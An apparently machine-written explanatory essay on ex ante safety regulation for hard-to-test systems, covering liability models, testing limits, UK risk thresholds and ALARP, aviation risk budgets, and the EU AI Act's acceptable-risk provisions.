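# Ex ante risk regulation for systems that cannot be fully tested before deployment

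## What ex ante risk regulation is and why AI systems strain it

Ex ante risk regulation requires the maker of a product to show that it is safe enough before anyone sells or uses it. Regulators treat airliners, nuclear reactors and new medicines this way. The maker runs tests and gathers evidence, and a regulator or another reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The main alternative is ex post liability, under which the maker releases the product first and pays for any harm it causes. Most legal systems use both, in proportions that vary by industry.

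This kind of regulation depends on predicting roughly how a product will behave from tests and an understanding of how it works. This is harder for AI systems because they encounter far more situations than anyone can test, and their developers often cannot explain from the design why a system responds as it does.

### Risk, thresholds and the burden of proof

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Union's AI Act uses the same definition, as Ebers (2024) notes in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper written with support from the technology industry group CCIA Europe. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a high-voltage cable or a dosage setting on a hospital pump. The risk it creates depends on who can come into contact with it, how often, and what happens when they do.

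*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. Regulators are mostly interested in residual risk, which they compare with a risk threshold, the level above which nobody may release or use the product. Aviation and nuclear regulators write some of their thresholds as numbers.

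A threshold is of little use until someone also decides who must prove what. When the evidence is inconclusive, a product can be released if the regulator has to prove danger, but is delayed if the maker has to prove safety. This burden of proof may hardly matter for a product that engineers understand well, because the evidence will settle the case either way, but it can decide the outcome for a new AI system.

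Ebers also distinguishes risks, which have statistical probabilities, from uncertainties, which nobody can yet quantify. A third group, the "unknown unknowns", consists of harms that nobody has thought to look for. A probability threshold is useful only for risks, because a reviewer needs an estimate to compare with it.

Regulation before release has five steps. For software that reads chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung, the regulator first sets a threshold, such as a tolerable rate of missed cases. The maker then gathers evidence by running the software on scans whose correct reading doctors already know and by analysing how it might fail. Next, a reviewer decides whether the evidence meets the threshold. Approval comes with conditions, for example that the software is used only for adults and with certain scanners, and that a radiologist confirms each result. Finally, the maker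 and the regulator monitor the software in use, and poor performance can reopen the decision. A fault in an early step undermines the later ones. For example, if nobody can measure whether the software meets the threshold, the reviewer cannot apply it, however much evidence the maker gathers.

### Rules before release and liability after harm

An alternative to ex ante regulation is liability, under which makers release what they like and pay for any damage. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of how to choose between them in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four factors: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

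*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formally models the second and third factors. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets y can lose no more than y, and it faces a suit only with probability q. Under liability alone, it therefore minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

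Suppose that a company worth $1 billion could cause $10 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of not being sued. Its expected loss is $500 million per accident, so it takes only as much care as it would to prevent a harm one-twentieth the size. A lawsuit is less likely when victims cannot trace a harm to its source, or when the harm is spread thinly across many people. Shavell gives health and environmental risks as examples.

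Regulation is also flawed in the model, because the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is. It therefore sets one standard to fit the average, which is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. In many cases, the best policy combines regulation with liability. The standard can then be somewhat lower than it would be without liability, because fear of liability leads the riskier companies to take more care than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing to regulation only when it is very weak, because companies are too poor to pay or too unlikely to be sued.

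Irreversible harm is another reason to act early, and a model that measures all losses in money does not capture it. A society can learn from the first accidents and adjust when the harm is small and reversible, but if the first accident is a catastrophe, it learns too late to prevent the damage.

Liability has a cost advantage over regulation. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, observes that its administrative costs arise only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator generally has to spend money more often. Litigation expenses reduce this advantage, since by several estimates each dollar that reaches a victim through the courts costs another dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

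Recent writing on AI divides over whether to emphasise regulation before harm or remedies after it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) stresses that tort suits take years, including the pending cases that link chatbots to psychosis and suicide. It proposes requiring authorisation before sale for some machine-learning systems with significant or severe consequences, and leaving most software, such as spell-checkers and route planners, to ordinary liability law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that many harms from AI emerge only through use, so even sophisticated rules cannot anticipate them, and that scholars should give more attention to remedies afterwards.

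That argument shows that rules applied before release will miss some problems. It gives less support to the claim that liability would work better, because opaque systems are hard to test and also make it hard for a claimant to prove what caused an injury. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* concedes this when it describes AI as destabilising the doctrines on which liability law depends.

### Why nobody can test everything

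A small delivery robot's behaviour might depend on 20 conditions, such as rain, light, the slope of the pavement and the number of pedestrians. If each condition had only five settings, there would be 5 to the power 20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Trying them all at one test a second would take about three million years.

Faster testing offers limited help. A simulator running a million tests a second would finish in about three years, but adding ten more conditions would extend that to nearly 30 million years. Five settings per condition is also a very coarse description of the world. The number of possible grey-scale pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 24,000 digits.

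Bridges and engines also face endless combinations of load, heat and wind, yet engineers can certify them with a modest number of tests because physical quantities mostly vary smoothly. If a beam bends slightly under ten tonnes and slightly more under twelve, an engineer can confidently predict how it will bend under eleven. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that the continuity of physical phenomena lets an inspector draw broad conclusions from a few sample points. Engineers also know the common ways a beam fails, such as fatigue, corrosion and overload, and can look for each. They cover what they cannot predict exactly with a safety margin, by building the beam to carry several times the load they expect.

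Software offers much less of this. The classic explanation is *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned that year from a panel advising the US government on its "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. It divides engineered products by how their makers come to trust them. Systems described by continuous mathematics have "no hidden surprises", because a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Older digital devices jumped between separate states, but had so few that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have enormous numbers of states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively one at a time. Software also has an enormous number of states, but it has neither the continuity nor the repetition.

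A recent failure shows how abrupt the jumps can be. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed update to a configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows computers failed, including machines in hospitals, banks and airlines. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) summarizes the company's first explanation, which was that it had validated the program in February, the program had run well for months, and only a data file had changed.

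Shaw's other example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. Under the written requirement, the computer had to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought this meant the position of the valves. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The program had done what its programmers thought was required, so testing it against their interpretation would have found nothing wrong.

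### What changes when software learns

In the reactor case, an investigator could at least find the misread requirement and correct the code. With learned software, this is often impossible. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples, which a training procedure uses to adjust the "weights", the many numerical values inside the model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a program that tells photographs of cats from those of dogs. When it labels a cat as a dog, no line of code contains the mistake. The developers can retrain the system on more pictures, but the new version will also make errors, possibly on pictures that the old one got right.

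Ordinary software testing also relies on two assumptions that machine learning breaks, according to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026). The first is that a program does the same thing each time it receives the same input. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so passing a test once shows only that the model can answer well, not that it always will. The second is that the tester has a rule for telling a right output from a wrong one. Such a rule is very hard to write for a summary of a patient's medical history.

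Certification schemes have the same problem. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, an evaluator can check specific claims about a product one by one, such as which encryption methods and key sizes it supports. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, finds that a learned component does not fit this method. Its behaviour cannot be written as a list of such claims, its version changes whenever its weights do, and its typical failures are "discovered rather than specified". It remains an open question what a requirement for such a component should assert.

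Shaw concludes that assurances about the output of generative AI can only be probabilistic, which is good enough for some uses. Shaw adds that the confidence required should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, since a person who is watching may catch an error before it does harm.

Some researchers think the contrast with older software is exaggerated. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points to the long history of surprising behaviour in operating systems, databases and networks, and argues that belief in AI's novelty has led developers to stop writing down what a system must do. The criticism is fair, and the CrowdStrike failure supports it. But much of the older discipline consists of checking a program against a precise specification, which nobody has for tasks such as recognising a dog in a photograph.

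### Three kinds of AI system

The difficulty differs across three groups of systems. Single-purpose products, such as driverless taxis and software that reads medical scans, do one job in a known setting. Their makers can define failure, count how often it happens, and keep the product out of settings where it works badly. The main obstacle is still the variety of real-world conditions.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no single use. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk standards for AI date from before such models and address narrower systems. Under those standards, the maker starts from the intended use. But the same frontier model may draft contracts and write computer code, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Testers therefore search for dangerous abilities without a complete list of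 what to look for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, while an opponent tries to make them fail. The obstacles Parnas listed for missile defence also apply to these weapons, although he was writing about conventional software. The designers could not know the characteristics of the targets and decoys before the battle, the enemy might disrupt the communications, and nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before its first real use.

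### Waiting and its price

The precautionary principle is one approach to a system that might be safe but that nobody can show to be safe. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and calls for regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely. It is most appealing when the possible harm is very large or permanent and the people exposed to it never agreed to bear it.

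The standard objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, is that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risk, including inaction. A regulator who holds back a driverless car may prevent the deaths it would cause, but may also allow more deaths caused by human drivers. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the car and refusing it. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein does accept that it might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

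Defenders of precaution can replace the strong form with a narrower one that places the burden on the maker only where the possible harm is severe and hard to undo. Whether a delay is then worthwhile depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm the review is likely to prevent. Suppose that a medical system would save 1,000 lives a year, that a review takes two years, and that the review would catch a hidden defect capable of killing 50,000 people. The delay would result in 2,000 deaths that the system could have prevented. Counting lives alone, the review is worthwhile if the chance of such a defect is above 4 per cent.

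For a familiar kind of product, past failures would give some idea of whether the true figure was nearer to 1 per cent or 10. For a new kind of AI system there may be no such record, and the limits of testing make it hard to create one. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Those who would wait for proof of safety before allowing deployment argue that a delayed benefit can still arrive later, while a catastrophe cannot be reversed. Their opponents answer that delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die during the review.

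## How safety regulators set an acceptable level of risk

Regulators set the acceptable level of risk above zero, because demanding zero risk would mean banning electricity, trains and most medicines. In older industries they have set this level in four main ways: by fixing a limit, by requiring any safeguard that is worth its cost, by comparing a new product with what it replaces, and by dividing a total allowance of risk among the possible causes of an accident. Many regulators combine several of these.

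### Fixed limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Layfield thought public opinion should underlie such judgements, but that the public had too little information to form a view. HSE responded with a scheme of three bands of risk for nuclear power, which it later extended to other workplace hazards.

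HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit on the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. Outside exceptional cases, higher risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and HSE does not usually require further reductions. Risks between that level and the upper limit are tolerable if the operator keeps reducing them as far as is reasonable. For comparison, a person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

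The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, uses the same bands. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, deals separately with the risk that any one person dies in a radiation accident. It puts the upper line at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower line at 1 in a million. An old plant that exceeds the upper line may keep running if the operator has a plan to reduce the risk soon and shows that no reasonable short-term improvement exists.

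Fixed limits give everyone the same minimum protection, no matter how profitable the activity that endangers them is. But HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. The risk in either industry could have been ten times higher and still met the limit for workers.

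A limit on average risk can also miss what people object to. In the late 1990s the public's risk of death from gas in the home was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants, who were often young. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres even though the past death rate was low.

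The lower line is meant to mark the point where inspectors stop asking for improvements, but it can become a target. For people living near nuclear sites, ONR's lower figure was a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) calls this overly conservative because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. It also says the figure led to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

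ONR's draft raises the figure to 0.1 millisieverts. It also renames these lower lines from "basic safety objectives" to "regulatory focus levels". ONR (2026) stresses in its consultation paper that operators need not treat them as targets. ONR intends to update the framework once a government panel on tolerable risk has reported. That work is behind schedule. Wangmo (2026) reported in September, in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

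### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires an operator to reduce risk beyond the upper limit, until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the Court of Appeal told the mine owner to weigh the risk against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a safeguard only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

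Under this test, the operator must buy a safeguard unless its cost, C, is greater than D × B. B is the value of the harm that the safeguard is expected to prevent, and D, the "disproportion factor", is the multiple of B that the cost must exceed to count as grossly disproportionate.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies this to a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its estimated probability is 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2003 prices, HSE valued the prevention of a death at £1,336,800, a permanent injury at £207,200, a serious injury at £20,500 and a slight one at £300. Multiplying each value by the number of people, the annual probability and the 25 years gives:

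- Deaths: £6,684
- Permanent injuries: £2,072
- Serious injuries: £512
- Slight injuries: £15

The total benefit of eliminating the risk is about £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would therefore have to buy a £60,000 safeguard that removed the risk entirely, but could argue that a £200,000 one was not reasonably practicable.

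That argument would be weak, because nobody knows the probability of such a rare explosion precisely. If the true probability were three times the estimate, the ceiling would rise to about £280,000 and the company would have to buy the £200,000 safeguard. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. It does not find a refusal convincing if the cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that factor, unless the company has already used the most cautious figures.

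The disproportion factor is also debatable. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* traces the usual figures to John Locke, a former head of HSE, who at the Sizewell B inquiry suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. At the chemical plant, a factor of 2 instead of 10 would cut the ceiling from £93,000 to less than £19,000.

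Some critics would drop the factor or the whole test. The lawyer Lloyd Nail (2025) recalls that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The UK government now plans to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed going further by abolishing a similar 50-year-old rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey, who calls the principle "a fair idea" but thinks it was ambiguous in practice and forced companies into ever stricter measures.

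The case for ALARP rests partly on the faults of simpler rules. As HSE points out, a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. A rule requiring everyone to use the best available technology ignores cost, and would make furniture factories install the clean rooms of medicine manufacturers. British regulators therefore combine ALARP with a fixed limit, above which a risk is intolerable and a cost-benefit calculation cannot justify it. ONR also does not consider whether the operator can afford the safeguard.

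Most ALARP decisions need no calculation, because the operator can adopt established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine. ONR notes that this helps less with novel hazards, where good practice is only the start of a more detailed justification. Developers of frontier AI models face this problem. Ziosi and colleagues find that these developers' emerging safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management, so a regulator could not simply adopt them.

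### At least as safe as what exists

French railway law requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. This principle, known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), avoids putting a price on life. The maker can take the threshold from accident records instead of deriving it from a theory of acceptable risk.

The test applies to overall risk, so a new system can pass even if one hazard gets worse. Suppose an old metro line averages four deaths every ten years, three from falls on to the track and one from driver error. A driverless replacement with platform doors might reduce deaths from falls to one but cause two through software faults. It would pass because total deaths would drop from four to three, even though software had caused none on the old line. A rule that no single hazard could get worse would have blocked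 the replacement, despite its lower total risk.

Britain has chosen a similar standard for driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Suppose drivers cause an average of 10 deaths per billion miles, and drunk drivers cause 30 per cent of those deaths while driving 1 per cent of the miles. Sober drivers then cause about 7 deaths per billion miles, so a car that only matched the average would be about 40 per cent more dangerous than a sober driver. Official statistics do not separate careful and competent drivers from the rest, however, so a regulator has to estimate how safe they are before applying the standard.

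Comparison with an older system has other weaknesses. It carries over the older system's faults, and once the new system is as safe as the old one, comparison does not by itself require further improvements, even cheap ones. It usually compares rates of harm, but total harm also depends on use. If driverless taxis were as safe per mile as human drivers but so cheap that people travelled twice as far, road deaths would double. Comparison also needs a predecessor, and while HSE uses it for novel hazards that resemble known ones, a general-purpose AI model has no single older product to match. A regulator could compare the model with a human adviser for one task and a search engine for another, and would get different thresholds.

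### Dividing a risk budget

A failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. European and American guidance derives this figure from the accident record.

1. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of aircraft systems, such as the controls or the electrical supply, accounted for about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours.
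3. An aircraft was assumed to have about 100 "failure conditions" that could lead to catastrophe, such as the loss of all pitch control. Sharing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A budget like this gives engineers a target they can design for. The team designing the flight controls cannot calculate the safety of the whole aircraft, but it can estimate how often its own components will fail and add backups until the estimate meets the target. The team may still be unable to demonstrate that the probability of failure is so small, which is especially hard to do for software.

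The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so it is not the overall chance of a crash. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, any one failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times, so it would most likely never occur. But 100 such conditions would together be expected to cause nine accidents. The fleet's safety therefore depends on most of the conditions being much rarer than the rule requires, or on there being fewer of them.

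The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was a round assumption, and a more complicated aircraft might have 500. If each only just met the limit, the total risk would be five times the original allowance. Adding up the shares also works only if the engineers have listed all the important conditions. They must find shared causes too, such as a fire that cuts both the main cable and its backup, or they will greatly underestimate the chance of losing both. The budget doesn't include failures that nobody thought of, which makes the method hard to transfer to learned systems whose failures developers mostly discover in use.

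### Who bears the risk, and how many die at once

HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. The usual justification is that workers are paid, know something of the danger and can in principle leave, whereas people who live beside a chemical plant may gain little from it and never agreed to the risk. The fixed limit protects these neighbours. A calculation of total costs and benefits leaves out the difference between them and workers, so a large profit for shareholders can outweigh a serious danger to a few neighbours. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, adds that if a safeguard moves risk on to other people, the operator must weigh the added risk to them against the safeguard's benefits.

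Timing also affects the threshold. HSE generally advises against significant new housing near a chemical plant if the residents' risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, one-tenth of its upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site equally safe could be very expensive. The same reasoning supports stricter thresholds before a product's release than after people depend on it.

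Limits on individual risk don't restrict how many people might die in a single accident. Suppose ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some technology every year. This could mean about ten separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million annual chance of a single accident that kills all ten million. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so both would count as broadly acceptable.

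Regulators therefore set separate limits for large accidents. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. ONR sets an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die later from cancer. This is 20 times lower than HSE's limit, for a minimum death toll twice as high, although the comparison is rough because the industries differ.

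Part of the reason is that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer to cause the same average number of deaths. ONR's limits for radiation doses outside a site follow this pattern. Accidents that would give someone a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert may happen up to once a year, and each tenfold increase in dose cuts the permitted frequency tenfold, down to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts.

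Regulators who lower the acceptable probability of an accident more than in proportion to its death toll assume that a disaster does more damage than the same number of separate deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, make land uninhabitable or destroy trust in a whole industry. The objection is that deaths matter equally whether people die together or separately, and that money spent on extra protection against disasters cannot be spent on everyday dangers. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* gives this objection some support, since it calls for officials to treat risks consistently and look for the most cost-effective ways to reduce them. The objection is convincing when the deaths are the only harm, but much weaker for an accident so large that a society could not recover from it.

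### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

Critics of numerical thresholds argue that "one in a million" sounds like a measurement but is usually the output of a model full of assumptions. HSE partly agrees, warning that accident records can mislead if the sample is too small or the technology has changed, and that decisions based on numerical estimates alone may not be safe enough. Practitioners such as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make similar complaints about the thresholds themselves in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

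Two people can also mean different things by the same number. The Open University's teaching material on communicating risk describes a one-in-a-million estimate as an upper bound, meaning that the true risk is probably much lower and could be zero. ONR wants operators to compare best estimates with its bands, because the bands came from real industrial data. A plant whose operator reports a cautious upper bound may therefore appear more dangerous than an identical plant whose operator reports a best estimate.

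Annual averages can also be abused. Suppose a week-long repair raises a plant's risk of a fatal accident to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Averaged over the year, the repair adds only 1 in 52,000 to the plant's risk. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification based solely on such averaging or on the short duration of the danger.

Defenders of numerical thresholds reply that a regulator who refuses to state a threshold still applies one. Every approval accepts some residual risk, and an outsider can often work out roughly how much. If a regulator requires one company to spend £20 million per life saved but excuses another from spending £5 million per life saved, it has valued lives at different rates. Spending the £20 million on the cheaper safeguard could have saved four lives instead of one.

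Stating the number also lets people challenge it. The government was able to criticise ONR's figure of 0.02 millisieverts as too strict because ONR had published it and anyone could compare it with the normal background dose. A law that asks only for an "acceptable" level of residual risk, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, gives critics less to dispute. People still disagree about who should choose the number. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that the government should choose it, not individual regulators, because this is a decision about what society will tolerate.

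A stated threshold is better than a hidden one, as its defenders argue, but stating it does not make the risk estimate compared with it any more reliable. A company can meet a limit of one in a million on paper by choosing favourable assumptions. When the probability is too uncertain to estimate, British regulators put more weight on how bad the harm could be. For instance, HSE may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and require strict controls. Frontier AI companies do something similar when they tie safeguards to what a model can do, without first estimating how likely anyone is to misuse it.

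## What AI rules say about acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to keep risk at an acceptable level but sets no figure for it. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, Article 9 leaves the judgement largely to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Under an EU code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They mostly base these on what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe.

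### The duties in Article 9

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 9* as updated in July 2026, sets out four steps that a provider must repeat throughout a system's life. For software that ranks job applicants, they would work as follows:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the software as intended. For example, it might give low scores to people who took time off work because of illness.
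2. The provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
3. It evaluates any further risks that monitoring reveals after release.
4. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks from step 1.

Article 3 of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Using the hiring software to choose which staff to dismiss would probably qualify, because managers would obviously be tempted to do it. The definition excludes harms that nobody could have predicted.

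Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider therefore does not have to answer for an employer's whole hiring policy. But taken literally, this limit also excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce, and such dangers could be the most serious.

Under the central duty, in paragraph 5, the risk that remains after the provider's measures must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first reduce risks through design, for instance by retraining the hiring software to ignore gaps in employment. It must then add controls where appropriate, such as having a person review each rejection, and give employers information and training. The paragraph does not specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice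 the provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree.

The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, it might allow the software to wrongly reject no more than 2 per cent of qualified applicants. The Act requires a threshold of this kind but gives no way to tell whether 2 per cent is low enough. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or invasion of privacy, and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

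The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, traced this phrase to EU law on medical devices, which defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission left this definition out of its AI proposal.

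The phrase had already caused trouble for makers of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP, under which a maker may consider cost. The standards body then clarified that makers in Europe could not take "economic considerations" into account. The organisations that certify devices complained that makers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

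The European Parliament proposed softer wording in 2023, and the final Act adopted part of it.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
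| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned |

The Parliament also wanted providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders in these decisions where relevant, but the final article omits this. It does adopt a proposal from the Council, which represents the member states, to cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

### How much reduction is enough

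Lawyers disagree about what the final wording requires. Suppose an extra safeguard would prevent €100,000 of expected harm. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the provider must add it only if it costs less than €100,000. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, the provider must spend up to €1 million. Under a literal reading of "technically feasible", the provider must add the safeguard whatever it costs, as long as engineers can build it.

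Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for a standard of reasonableness, borrowed from the law of negligence. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. To keep providers from using this flexibility to save money, Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted reducing risk to count for more than saving costs, and suggested ALARP as a compromise.

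Teichmann reads ALARP into the final Act, although Article 9 mentions neither cost nor gross disproportion. A literal reading is worse, because a developer can always run one more test and would never know when to stop. Some cost-based limit is therefore likely, but the text leaves open whether it should be ALARP or an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Ebers criticises the Act for leaving out a comparison of a system's risks with its benefits. Suppose doctors miss 10 tumours in every 100 when working alone, but only 5 when they use a certain program. A reviewer who considers only the program's risks would count the 5 missed tumours but not the 5 extra ones that doctors find with its help. Ebers adds that failing to use AI has disadvantages too, which a law focused on harm can overlook.

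The word "acceptable" is broad enough to let a reviewer weigh a system's benefits against its risks, although Article 9 does not require it. Such a comparison calls for caution because the provider has an incentive to exaggerate the benefits, and the people who gain may not be the people who are harmed. For example, a hiring program that saves employers money does not compensate an applicant it rejects because of a disability.

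Ebers also argues that the Act relies too little on empirical evidence. It mostly categorizes systems by risk using a list of uses, so hiring software counts as high-risk whatever its record, unless the provider can show that an exception applies. This is hard to avoid for new products, which have no record yet, so the criticism is stronger for products that have been in use for years.

There is also a dispute over who should decide what risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that if the law defers to the "state of the art", large technology companies will in effect set the acceptable level. They cited Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, which they attributed to competition with OpenAI. Technical standards bodies could decide instead, but their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights.

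### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but it may also comply in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since August 2026.

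A company that signs the code decides for itself what risk is acceptable and writes its criteria into a safety framework. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, it normally defines a series of tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company describes the safeguards that each tier requires and explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

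The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, or users find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The code requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be verbal, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. One company might use "unlikely" for a 1 in 10 chance and another for 1 in 10,000, and readers could not tell from the word which was meant.

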